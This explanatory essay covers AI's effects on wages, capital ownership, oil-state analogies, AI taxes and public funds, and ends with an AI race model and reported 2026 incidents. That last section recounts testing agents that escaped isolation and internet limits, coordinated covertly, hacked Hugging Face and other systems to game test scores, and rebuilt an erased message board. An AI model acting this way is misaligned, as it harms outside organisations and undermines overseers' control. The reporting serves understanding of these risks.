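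Korinek and Suh simulate four cases. If machines gradually take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks, wages rise forever and output grows by about 2% a year, according to *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the simulations. If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow for a while and collapse before automation is complete. If it takes five years, output grows even faster and wages also collapse. In the last case, AI quickly takes over many mental tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, so wages collapse and then recover once people have built enough capital.

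*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) sounds more reassuring. It finds that people's total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before it, because a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to produce. If the market pays them enough to stay outside the zone, they must be earning at least as much as they would inside it.

The two results are compatible because they use different starting points. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power, which is the top row of the table, while Korinek and Suh measure the fall from a peak further down the table. In the example, the wage falls from about 2.6 to 1.0, which is also what workers earned with no machines. Someone who earns 2.6 today could therefore lose more than half their wage even if Restrepo is right. His workers would also need land and energy for their zone, and would have to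 outbid the AGI economy for them. He acknowledges that his argument fails if such resources are scarce, though he expects AGI to increase their supply. Korinek and Suh are more pessimistic, and find that scarce minerals could stop growth and depress wages further.

Restrepo also explains why wages would stop following growth. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy is bottleneck work, while hospitality and crafts are supplementary. AI eventually does every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside AI. A person who does bottleneck work then earns the value of the computing power that her work saves. If it would take $30 of computing power to replace an hour of an accountant's time, she earns $30 an hour, even if the economy is a thousand times larger than today.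 People who do supplementary work earn less than it would cost to replace them, since otherwise somebody would automate their jobs.

In Restrepo's model, wages can keep rising if AI also does scientific research, because each unit of computing and each hour of work then produces more. But wages still rise more slowly than output, so labour's share of income goes to zero whether or not AI does research.

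Labour's share of income might take a while to fall close to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10^16 to 10^18 operations per second for a human brain and about 10^21 for all the world's computers. On those estimates, eight billion brains have between 80,000 and 8 million times the computing power of the computers. If the world's computing power doubled every year, it would match the brains' in about 16 to 23 years. In his model, the labour share could then be at most 50%, and ten years later at most 0.1%. This assumes that a machine needs as much computing power as a brain to do the same job, and it could need far more or far less.

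People might also refuse to let machines do certain jobs. Korinek and Suh mention priests and judges, and find that enough jobs of this kind could keep wages growing even when full automation is possible. Restrepo doubts that people would keep insisting on humans if machines did the work much better. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child away from a much better AI doctor because it lacks a human touch. His argument is harder to apply to judges, because people may want judges to be human for reasons other than skill.

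*Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, describes how automation could make a whole country poorer. In their model, young people save part of their wages, which pays for new capital. Software that lasts for years reduces the demand for new programmers, so young people earn and save less, and the country eventually has less capital. National income can therefore rise at first and later fall below where it started. This result depends on wages being the main source of savings. Trammell and Patel expect the opposite, because income would be moving towards the rich, who tend to save more than the poor.

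### Anthropic's scenarios for 2030

Anthropic published its own economic model in September 2026, in a report called *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Korinek, Charles Jones and three other researchers wrote the report, according to El Colombiano's *La IA podría dejar sin empleo a uno de cada cinco trabajadores*. The model treats each job as a set of tasks that AI can leave alone, assist with or take over, and includes new tasks that AI creates.

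The modest scenario gives AI about the same economic effect as the internet. In the substantial one, AI can do around half of all knowledge work by 2030, but many companies have not yet adopted it. In the extreme one, AI does nearly all knowledge work without human help, which would probably require AI that improves itself, according to Business Today's *What AI economy looks like?*

Multiplying the forecasts of output that Brown (2026), in *How AI might reshape the economy*, published by the labour shares that The National reported gives the amounts that workers and owners would receive:

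| Scenario for 2030 | US output, trillions | Labour share | To workers, trillions | To owners, trillions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $33.6 | about 60% | $20.1 | $13.4 |
| Modest | $34.1 | 59.4% | $20.3 | $13.8 |
| Substantial | $36.3 | 56.1% | $20.4 | $16.0 |
| Extreme | $44.4 | 45.2% | $20.1 | $24.4 |

Workers as a group receive almost the same amount in every row. Owners receive practically all the additional output, and in the extreme scenario their income is about 80% higher than it would be without AI.

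The total does not show the large differences between workers. In the extreme scenario, 17.9% of white-collar workers are unemployed, and those who still have jobs earn over 10% less than they would without AI. Electricians and nurses may earn more, according to Yeni Şafak's *AI to boost US economy 32% by 2030 but widen wealth gap*. But the model leaves out government policy and progress in robotics, which could threaten their jobs too.

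Anthropic assigns no probabilities to the scenarios and says they are not predictions. El Colombiano notes that the report did not go through independent peer review. Eighteen outside economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask them to endorse it. The report isn't fully independent of the academic models, because Korinek co-wrote one of them and Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. The agreement between the report and the models that income would move to owners is therefore somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

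### Who owns the capital

If everyone owned an equal part of the economy, people could live on income from capital without working, even if the labour share fell to zero. But about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. Shares are even more concentrated than wealth overall. Of the publicly traded shares that American households hold, the richest 1% own 54%, the next 9% own 39%, and the poorer half own 1%.

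In Anthropic's extreme scenario, owners of capital receive about $11 trillion a year more than they would without AI. If households split this in proportion to the company shares they own now, a household in the poorer half would get an average of roughly $1,700 a year, and one in the richest 1% about $4.5 million. An office worker whose salary fell from $80,000 to $72,000 would lose $8,000 a year, several times that $1,700. This is only a rough illustration, because households also own homes and private businesses, foreigners own some American shares, and some of the money replaces worn-out equipment.

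Owning a home would not help a family much. Trammell and Patel point out that a cheap house contributes nothing to the production of chips or robots, so its value might not rise with the rest of the economy. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which shows how little of the house's value comes from land. Still, a family that owns its home has somewhere to live if its wages disappear, and this may matter more to the family than missing a boom.

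The fastest-growing companies are often private, and ordinary savers can rarely invest in them. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital grew from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. Trammell and Patel expect that share to keep growing, because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. New fortunes have also tended to displace old ones, because people with little money could found companies and become rich. If the founders are AI systems that investors own, this source of turnover ends, and a family that spends its fortune could never earn it back.

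Trammell and Patel conclude that without strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when full automation arrived and who then saved the most, or to their heirs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, agrees with them about Piketty's account of the past but finds some of their assumptions absurd, including that AI will create a world stable enough for families to pass on wealth for generations and that this world will go on supporting human life.

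Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) separates the essay's claim that the labour share will go to zero from its claim that only a global tax on capital could then prevent extreme inequality. Someone could accept the first claim but reject the second because a government could, for example, buy shares and pay every citizen a dividend. This would make ownership more equal without an annual tax on private wealth, but the government would have to buy the shares before their prices reflected what AI was going to earn.

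### Two views of what money will buy

The writer L Rudolf L argues that capital will matter more than ever once AI can replace human work. Today it is surprisingly hard to buy talent. Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX, and had far more money, yet SpaceX is well ahead. Exceptional people are rare and hard to recognise, and often they don't want to work for whoever pays most. Anyone who can afford the chips can run copies of an exceptional AI system, so a rich owner would no longer need to find and persuade such people. People without money would then have nothing to offer, because their talent would no longer be needed.

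Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks that owning capital would not keep people in control even if everything stayed peaceful and courts enforced every contract. He compares humanity to European landowners before the Industrial Revolution. They owned most of the capital and dominated politics, so they should have been ideally placed to own the factories and railways too. Within 100 to 200 years they had lost most of their relative power. The new wealth took forms they did not understand, and most of it went to new companies in which they had no stake. Investors in an AI economy would face the same problem, and they would know far less about their companies than the AI systems running them.

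Millidge adds that even a small leak would erode people's share of the wealth. If 1% of the owners' wealth passes to AI systems in every round of investment and never comes back, people hold half after 69 rounds. If 10% passes each time, this takes about seven rounds.

A reader objected that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average, and that most people would be glad to have their lives. Many members of the British House of Lords kept their estates after Parliament took away the House's power to block budgets in 1911. Their property protected their standard of living much better than it protected their control over the country. Millidge himself expects people to become richer in the AI economy while their share of it shrinks.

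The landowners also faced rivals who worked for themselves. Another reader imagined an industrial revolution in which most factory owners and workers were devoted to enriching the aristocracy, in which case the old families would have kept their position. So L Rudolf L's prediction fits a future in which AI systems reliably serve their owners, and Millidge's fits one in which some AI systems pursue their own goals. Loyal AI would let owners keep their share but would give nothing to people who own no capital.

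### How slowly people could lose their share

Even without theft or better investments, AI systems could come to own more than people simply by spending less. Say that people own 99% of all capital, and funds that belong in practice to AI systems own 1%. Everyone earns 10% a year. People spend 3 percentage points of that on living, so their capital grows by 7%, while the AI-held funds reinvest everything. The two sides have equal holdings after

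ln(99)/ln(1.10/1.07) ≈ 166 years

People's share of capital falls slowly at first, to about 96% after 50 years and 86% after 100. By the time it reaches half, they have about 76,000 times as much capital as at the start, so few of them would feel that anything had gone wrong.

Higher returns could make this happen much faster. Trammell and Patel consider an economy in which capital earns 100% a year. If people still spent 30% of their returns, they would lose their majority after about 28 years, compared with about 300 years if they spent only 3%. The fraction of their returns that people spend therefore matters most, and very rich people can live well on a tiny fraction.

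The gap must also persist for generations, and governments could close it. A yearly tax of about 3% on AI-held funds would keep the human share of wealth from shrinking. So would a spending rule like the American one for charitable foundations, which must generally spend 5% of their assets each year. If returns were 10%, this rule would make AI-held funds grow more slowly than people's wealth, and the human share would rise. Trammell and Patel warn that foundations can get around the rule, and that 5% would have little effect if capital earned many times as much.

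Somebody also has to give the AI systems their first 1%. No country lets software own property in its own name, and the company without members that Shawn Bayern proposed would need a founder who gave money away. In the example, though, a pension fund still counts as a human owner even if its AI manager makes every decision. Official statistics could therefore show people owning 99% of everything long after they had stopped deciding what to do with it.

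### What makes other people respect ownership

A share certificate is useful because the company keeps a list of its owners, courts will order the company to pay them, and police will enforce those orders. People do these jobs today. If AI systems did them, an owner's wealth would depend on whether those systems obeyed a powerful person who told them to ignore her claim.

Trammell and Patel accept that a ruling elite with an obedient robot army could suppress revolts much more easily. But they think people could have power without being useful workers, and that the ability to do great damage may be enough. AI might let many people build weapons, and a society could perhaps arrange for everyone to have enough destructive power to demand a say, but not enough to destroy everything. They compare this arrangement to going to the gym, which keeps people fit now that their jobs no longer do.

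Someone who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* argued against this idea in a comment on the essay. Biological weapons kill people, the commenter reasoned, so they would threaten a government less as machines took over its work. The commenter added that if the threat did work, a large population that could move freely would be a danger the government had good reason to reduce. This objection applies only where people's power rests on the threat of violence.

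AI systems might respect property among themselves, since companies that trade with one another need contracts and courts, but stop honouring human claims. This would be more likely if they didn't need people's trust for anything. A society can protect some owners while robbing others. American courts, for example, upheld settlers' land titles throughout the 19th century while the government took land from Native Americans, often in breach of its own treaties.

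### People who own nothing

L Rudolf L thinks that charity alone might prevent poverty if growth were fast enough. By his estimate, the wealth of American billionaires would have to double 16 times before 1% of it could give everyone on Earth the equivalent of $500,000. At 10% growth a year, that would take about 116 years, which is too late to help anyone who loses a job in 2030. Relying on charity would also leave recipients dependent on the donors' goodwill.

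Taxes do not depend on goodwill, and Trammell and Patel argue that full automation would make redistribution easier in one way. Governments now let people keep much of what they earn so that they will work hard, and that reason disappears when machines do the work. Trammell and Patel particularly favour taxing large inheritances. Around half of the money people leave behind is what they happened not to have spent when they died, so taxing inheritances should discourage saving less than other taxes on capital would.

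Taxes on capital would still slow growth, because in such an economy growth comes from reinvested returns. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) treat setting the tax rate as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake. Taking more now leaves less capital to grow, so the best rate depends on how much people care about the future.

Investors could also avoid a tax by investing elsewhere. If two countries start with equal amounts of capital and one raises its tax, investors may put all their new money into the other. With returns of 5% a year, the low-tax country would have twice as much capital as the other after about eight years. With returns of 100% a year, this would take about seven months. Robot factories would not need skilled workers nearby, so they could go almost anywhere, and a country that attracted enough of them might become too powerful for the others to punish.

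People in countries with little capital have the weakest claim to the income it earns. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones by importing equipment and using it with cheap labour. Trammell and Patel expect this to slow or stop when labour is no longer worth much. Natural resources would replace little of the lost income, because they earn only about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of those in poor countries. Americans without shares can at least vote for a government that promises to tax the owners, but someone in Malawi has no vote in the country where the data centres are.

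## Oil states as evidence on governments that do not need their citizens' work

A vote for higher taxes on capital helps people only if the government still has reasons to listen to voters. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect those reasons to weaken. They argue that a state funded by taxes from AI companies, like one funded by oil, would have less reason to educate, consult or protect its people. (Laine also publishes as L Rudolf L.)

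Today a government that builds a school gets some of the money back, because better-educated people earn more and pay more tax. If AI did their jobs, the school would only be a cost. Parents might still want human teachers for their children, but Drago and Laine think nobody who could afford to fund schools would gain from it.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of it in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of state revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. They would take a rise in the corporate tax share towards these oil shares as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun. But Norway spends heavily on schools and hospitals, so a high share is not enough to make a government neglect its people.

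### How oil money could weaken citizens

A rentier state funds itself with income from an asset such as oil rather than taxes on its citizens' work. Hossein Mahdavy gave the term its modern meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. Researchers have since proposed several ways such income could keep rulers in power, and *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) brings them together.

One explanation is low taxation. Historians have argued that people in England and France demanded a say in government when their kings tried to raise taxes. A ruler with enough oil can leave people almost untaxed, and they may then question the government less. The political scientist John Waterbury doubted that this explains much in the Middle East, where he found that heavy taxes had caused revolts but no pressure for democracy.

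Oil money also pays for repression by the army and police, and for patronage, such as government jobs and subsidies for people who might otherwise oppose the ruler. Saudi Arabia used both in early 2011, when protests were spreading through the Arab world. King Abdullah announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, wages and benefits, along with 60,000 new jobs in the ministry that runs the police.

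Ross also considers an explanation based on citizens' education and jobs rather than the government's actions. When a country grows rich through industry, more of its people get an education and specialised jobs, which make them harder to replace and better able to organise. Oil production needs few workers, so a country can grow rich from it without these changes. Of all the explanations, this is the closest to the fear about AI, which could take away specialised jobs that people already have.

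### The dispute over the evidence

Ross tested these ideas on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country's democracy from 0 to 10 and estimated, in simplified form,

score = 0.25 × score five years earlier − 0.035 × oil + other factors

where oil is the value of fuel exports as a percentage of national output, also five years earlier. The other factors include income per person, other minerals and the Muslim share of the population. In Kuwait, Nigeria and Angola, fuel exports were worth about 45% of output, which would lower the score by about 1.5 points.

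The effect was much weaker in rich countries. Ross imagined a country of 20 million people that starts to export $10 billion of oil a year. Its democracy score would fall by 0.93 points within five years if its income per person had been $800, but by only 0.16 if it had been $8,000. He noted that large oil discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

Exports of food and other crops did not make countries less democratic. This supports the idea that needing people's work matters, since farming employs many people and most of the money goes to them before it reaches the state. The evidence on how oil makes countries less democratic is weaker. When Ross accounted for the share of government revenue that came from ordinary taxes, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Accounting for government consumption shrank it by 7%, and accounting for military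 spending shrank it by 6%, so each factor left most of the effect unexplained.

Comparisons between countries can also mislead. Saudi Arabia might be less democratic than Sweden because of its history rather than its oil. When Ross allowed for the separate histories of the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 40%. When he compared each country only with itself over time, the effect was no longer statistically significant, a result he reported in a footnote.

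Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, based their study on that comparison, using data going back to 1800. If oil helps dictators stay in power, a country should become less democratic as its oil income grows. They found no such tendency. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals, eight looked less democratic when resource income was higher, 19 looked more democratic, and 26 showed no clear pattern.

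Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that this approach lacked a control group. The oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy, so oil may have held the oil countries back.

Andersen and Ross also argued that most of those two centuries were no evidence about oil-funded governments, because a few foreign companies kept much of the profit until the 1970s. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on it, and by one estimate the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate, but after 1980 those without oil did so more than twice as often. Andersen and Ross found this change even when they used Haber and Menaldo's data and compared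 each country with itself over time.

This convincingly answers the claim that oil has no effect, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person would lower a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the drop would be 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross estimate that oil explains about 4.5% of the variation in democracy within authoritarian producers since then. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by Thad Dunning that found the opposite pattern in Latin America, where dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democratic.

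Andersen and Ross also cite studies finding that oil helped dictatorships survive but had no average effect on countries that were already democratic. If AI income worked the same way, it would do more to keep China's government in power than to end elections in the United States. Oil can still weaken an individual democracy, as in Venezuela, where elected leaders used a state oil company to help entrench themselves after four decades of democracy.

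AI profits now go mostly to private companies, as oil profits did until the 1970s, and the trouble in the oil states appeared after the money reached the government. A state that taxed AI heavily or bought large stakes in it would also be shifting profits to the government, even if it did so to help its citizens.

### Norway, Alaska and Saudi Arabia

Norway's oil fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner, about $2.35 trillion, at the end of September 2026, according to Milliyet's *Norveç Varlık Fonu üçüncü çeyrekte zarar açıkladı* (2026). Alaska's is worth more than $75 billion, according to Loria's *Alaska’s Oil Dividend Is Back With More Stimulus Checks* (2026). Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund reported about $913 billion for the end of 2024, though it is more like a company that builds cities and buys businesses than a savings account.

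| | Norway | Alaska | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fund per person | about $420,000 | about $100,000 | about $47,000 per citizen |
| Cash payments | none; the fund supports the state budget | $1,000 each in 2025 | about $80 a month each to roughly half the citizens |
| Institutions before the oil | parliament since 1814, oil found in 1969 | elected legislature since 1913, largest field found in 1968 | kingdom founded in 1932, oil found in 1938 |
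| Who controls the fund | government and elected parliament | state corporation and elected legislature | the crown prince, who chairs its board |

An Alaskan and a Saudi on the payment scheme each receive about $1,000 a year, but only the Alaskan can vote out the people who set the amount. The size of a payment is therefore a poor measure of its recipients' influence.

Norway had 155 years of parliamentary history before it found oil, and its voters could punish a government that wasted the money. Norway also kept taxing wages and sales, so the state still depends on its people's work for much of its revenue. Alaska, by contrast, abolished its income tax in 1980 and has since relied on oil and the investment fund it built from oil revenue.

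Some dictators have also spent oil money on their people. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths per thousand births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman and from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Equatorial Guinea's oil boom began only in the 1990s, so it had less time to spend the money, but most of it went to the president's circle.

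*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) is therefore wrong to claim that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in "abject poverty". Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the dangers that rulers face. Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970 during an armed rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over with clinics and schools. This is only partly reassuring, because a ruler whom nobody could threaten would not have that reason.

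### What oil cannot do

In the autumn of 1978, oil workers in Iran went on strike against the Shah, and production fell from almost 6 million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. The Shah had spent much of the country's oil money on his army. In February 1979 its commanders declared themselves neutral, and his government fell within hours. An oil state can do without taxes from most of its people, but it still needs some of them to pump the oil and serve in the army.

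Kulveit and colleagues write that citizens provide a state with taxes, security forces and the people who run its legal system. Oil replaces only the taxes. AI could eventually replace all three, which would make a strike or mutiny like Iran's impossible. The danger could therefore become greater than the history of oil states suggests. Drago and Laine add that oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to prepare their people for other work, whereas AI keeps improving.

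Oil states also face pressure from abroad. In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the exiled emir promised to restore the parliament he had dissolved four years earlier. He needed other countries to retake Kuwait for him. Kuwaitis elected a new parliament in 1992, but a later emir suspended parliament in May 2024. A state with the most powerful AI would depend less on foreign protection, but most states would not have that AI. Some would need foreign chips or models even to run their own ministries.

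Other differences make the comparison too gloomy. Most oil dictatorships had no strong parliament when the money arrived, while AI companies have grown largely in the United States, which has long-established courts and regular elections. Oil states also sell mainly to foreigners, whereas AI companies sell to businesses at home, many of which depend on local customers. For some time, then, a government that let its people become poor would reduce its own tax revenue. And AI companies, unlike oilfields, could move abroad when taxes rise, so no government could be as sure of its AI income as Saudi Arabia is of its oil income.

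### Taxes on AI

Drago and Laine would rather keep people's work valuable than pay people whose work is no longer needed. They want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive, and later to give everyone AI that they personally control. But they also predict that companies will get better results by removing people from the work. If they are right, the plan would require companies to give up profits. Most other proposals would give people another source of income if they lose their wages.

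A tax on the tokens that language models process would raise more money as AI did more work. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* urges governments to pass one soon, while they still have an incentive to care for their citizens. Anthropic included taxes on computing and tokens in a list of policy ideas in October 2025, although it would have to pay them. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders and the Democratic staff of a US Senate committee called for a "robot tax" on large companies.

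Suppose the government collects $15,000 a year in taxes on a clerk's wages, and an AI agent does the same job with 2 billion tokens a year. To replace the lost revenue, the government would have to tax tokens at $7.50 per million. If the next model needed only a fifth as many tokens, the same rate would raise $3,000. Lawmakers would have to keep adjusting the rate, and companies would have a reason to report fewer tokens or run their models abroad. A tax on what customers pay for AI services would avoid some of these problems, because it could apply wherever the computers were.

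With either tax, the government might hesitate to regulate the few companies it depended on for revenue. It could reduce this risk by saving most of the money, as Norway does with its oil revenue, so that no single year's budget depended on the tax.

### Public funds and dividends

A public fund gives the state a share of AI profits without a special tax. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, and in August the government took a stake of almost 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Norway already earns money from AI through its fund. The fund owns about 1.5% of the shares in the world's listed companies, including $65.4 billion of shares in the chip designer Nvidia, according to Hindustan Times' *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund loses $30 billion in Q3* (2026). The Nvidia stake is worth nearly $12,000 per Norwegian.

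Whoever runs such a fund has power over the companies in it. A president who controlled large stakes in AI developers could reward friendly ones and influence how their systems behave. Norway reduces this danger by investing only abroad and spreading the money over some 7,100 companies, but an American fund that did the same would exclude most of the companies it was meant to hold shares in.

A fund that paid each year's return to the public would also pay very uneven amounts. Norway's earned 15.1% in 2025, according to NBIM's *Annual report 2025*, written by the fund's manager, and another 9.4% in the first half of 2026, as NBIM's *The investments* (2026) reports. In the next three months it lost money. Norwegian governments therefore follow a rule of spending, on average, about 3% of the fund a year, which is roughly what they expect it to earn after inflation. If they paid this out as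 a dividend, each of the 5.6 million Norwegians would get

$2,352 billion × 0.03 / 5.6 million ≈ $12,600 a year

A family of four could live on that, modestly. But the United States has about 340 million people, and to pay them the same amount at the same rate it would need a fund of

$12,600 × 340 million / 0.03 ≈ $143 trillion

Norway's fund has 72% of its money in shares, about $1.7 trillion. If that is 1.5% of the value of the world's listed companies, those companies are worth about $113 trillion in total. The American fund would have to be worth more than all of them. A $10 trillion fund, more than four times the size of Norway's, would pay each American about $880 a year if it paid out 3% annually. AI could increase these amounts by making shares more valuable or raising returns. If the fund could safely pay out 10% a year, the dividend would be about $2,900, still far below a wage.

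Alaska shows that a dividend can shrink even when everybody can see it happening. The $1,000 payment of 2025 was the smallest ever after adjusting for inflation, according to KTOO's *Hey Alaskans, it's time to file for your PFD* (2026). For 2026, Governor Mike Dunleavy proposed about $3,600, which would have used about half of the state's savings. Some legislators objected that oil prices were low, and others wanted to spend the money on schools. In the end, residents received $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs, according to El Cronista's *Alaska sends $1,200 payments in October* (2026).

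Alaska's constitution protects the money in the fund but not the dividend. The state's supreme court confirmed in 2017 that the legislature decides each year how much to pay. A stronger guarantee would make the dividend safer, but when money was short, the state would have to cut school funding before the dividend or bring back an income tax. An income tax would be a difficult choice in a country where hardly anyone earned a wage.

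### Giving citizens shares

If people owned the shares themselves, no legislature would have to approve their income each year. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed in 2021 that large companies hand over 2.5% of their value each year, with the option of paying in shares, to be distributed to all adult citizens. Citizens would own about 22% of a company after ten years if it always paid in new shares and they kept them.

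A much smaller version is now American law. Under a tax act of July 2025, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account for every American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that hold shares in American companies, and the child generally cannot take it out before turning 18. At 7% a year, it would grow to about $3,400 by then. The accounts do nothing for an office worker who loses her job in 2030, and the children will own shares only in publicly traded companies.

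People who need money will also sell their shares. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply to managers and traders, often because inflation had destroyed their savings. A ban on selling would have kept ownership broad on paper, but managers have little reason to fear owners who can neither sell their shares nor easily organise to vote them. The income from the shares then depends on the government to enforce the owners' rights, much as a government dividend does.

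## Competing AI developers and their failures of control in 2026

Taxes on AI profits and shares in AI companies can support people only as long as the developers keep their systems under control. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave an early mathematical account of why competing developers might fail to do so. In its model, each team can move faster by giving up some safety, and the winning team's level of safety determines the risk for everyone.

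### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster. If µ is high, capability decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

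Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take three teams with µ = 1 and e = 0.5, and suppose that nobody knows any team's capability, not even their own. If one team lowers its safety by 0.03, its chance of winning rises by about 3 percentage points. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e to the team. But it would have won a third of the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 3% risk of disaster. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

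(0.03/µ) × s × e = 0.03/n, or s = µ/(en)

Here s is 2/3, so the probability of disaster is 1/3. Every team would be better off if all three chose complete safety, but each could then gain a little by being the first to reduce its safety.

The results change if teams know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks the weaker it is. If everyone knows every team's capability, the leader needs just enough speed to discourage the runner-up, and chooses

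s = lead/e

up to a maximum of 1. With e = 0.5, a leader that is ahead by 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% risk of disaster. One that is ahead by 0.5 or more can afford complete safety. The formulas give these average risks for µ = 1 and e = 0.5:

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
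| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous in all these cases, but they can make it safer when skill matters much more and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 6, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because a weak team is then unlikely to win.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know their position in the race. Teams that know nothing about their position all behave alike, while teams that know they are weak, or that a rival is close behind, have a reason to take risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar effect in its title.

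In the model, the race is a single event in which each team knows how safe its own AI is and only the winner can do harm. In 2026, several developers caused harm during the race and learned only afterwards how weak their precautions had been.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well the agents could hack, with fewer safeguards than its products have. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, exchanged messages on an improvised board and searched other companies' systems for answers to the test.

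About 1,200 agents used the board, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), and AFP reported that nearly 700 joined the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own programs on 41 Hugging Face servers. They also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), and gained control of part of OpenAI's research systems.

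The agents were trying to pass the test. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Most agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they kept going because they expected stricter scoring than OpenAI used. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar cheating. This resembles Christiano's worry that trial and error produces systems that pursue whatever people measure, although here the measure was a test score and not a company's profit.

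People at OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents. An internal team noticed the agents' messages and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. In early July, security staff rebuilt the affected system after it failed, which erased the agents' message board. The people in charge did not understand what the board was for, and the agents had built another by 8 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

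OpenAI could have switched off its agents at any time, but human control also depends on understanding what they are doing. The company let them continue for about eight weeks because nobody with the authority to stop them had put the warnings together. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack a major warning shot that might be the last.

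It is much less clear whether competition was to blame. OpenAI may have kept testing because it feared falling behind, or its teams may have failed to pass on what they knew. The independent investigation cannot settle this because it did not cover the decisions to let the agents continue in May and June. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two members of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research for a total of six days. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July.

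OpenAI's rivals had similar failures. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, and Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Meta also said that one or more of its models had hacked real systems during testing, Axios reports. Because the problem occurred at several companies, one careless team at OpenAI can't fully explain it. The common cause could be competitive pressure or the similar ways the companies train and test their models.

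### Pledges and pauses

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards when a new version of its safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This resembles the race model when everyone's capability is known, where the leader's safety depends on its lead.

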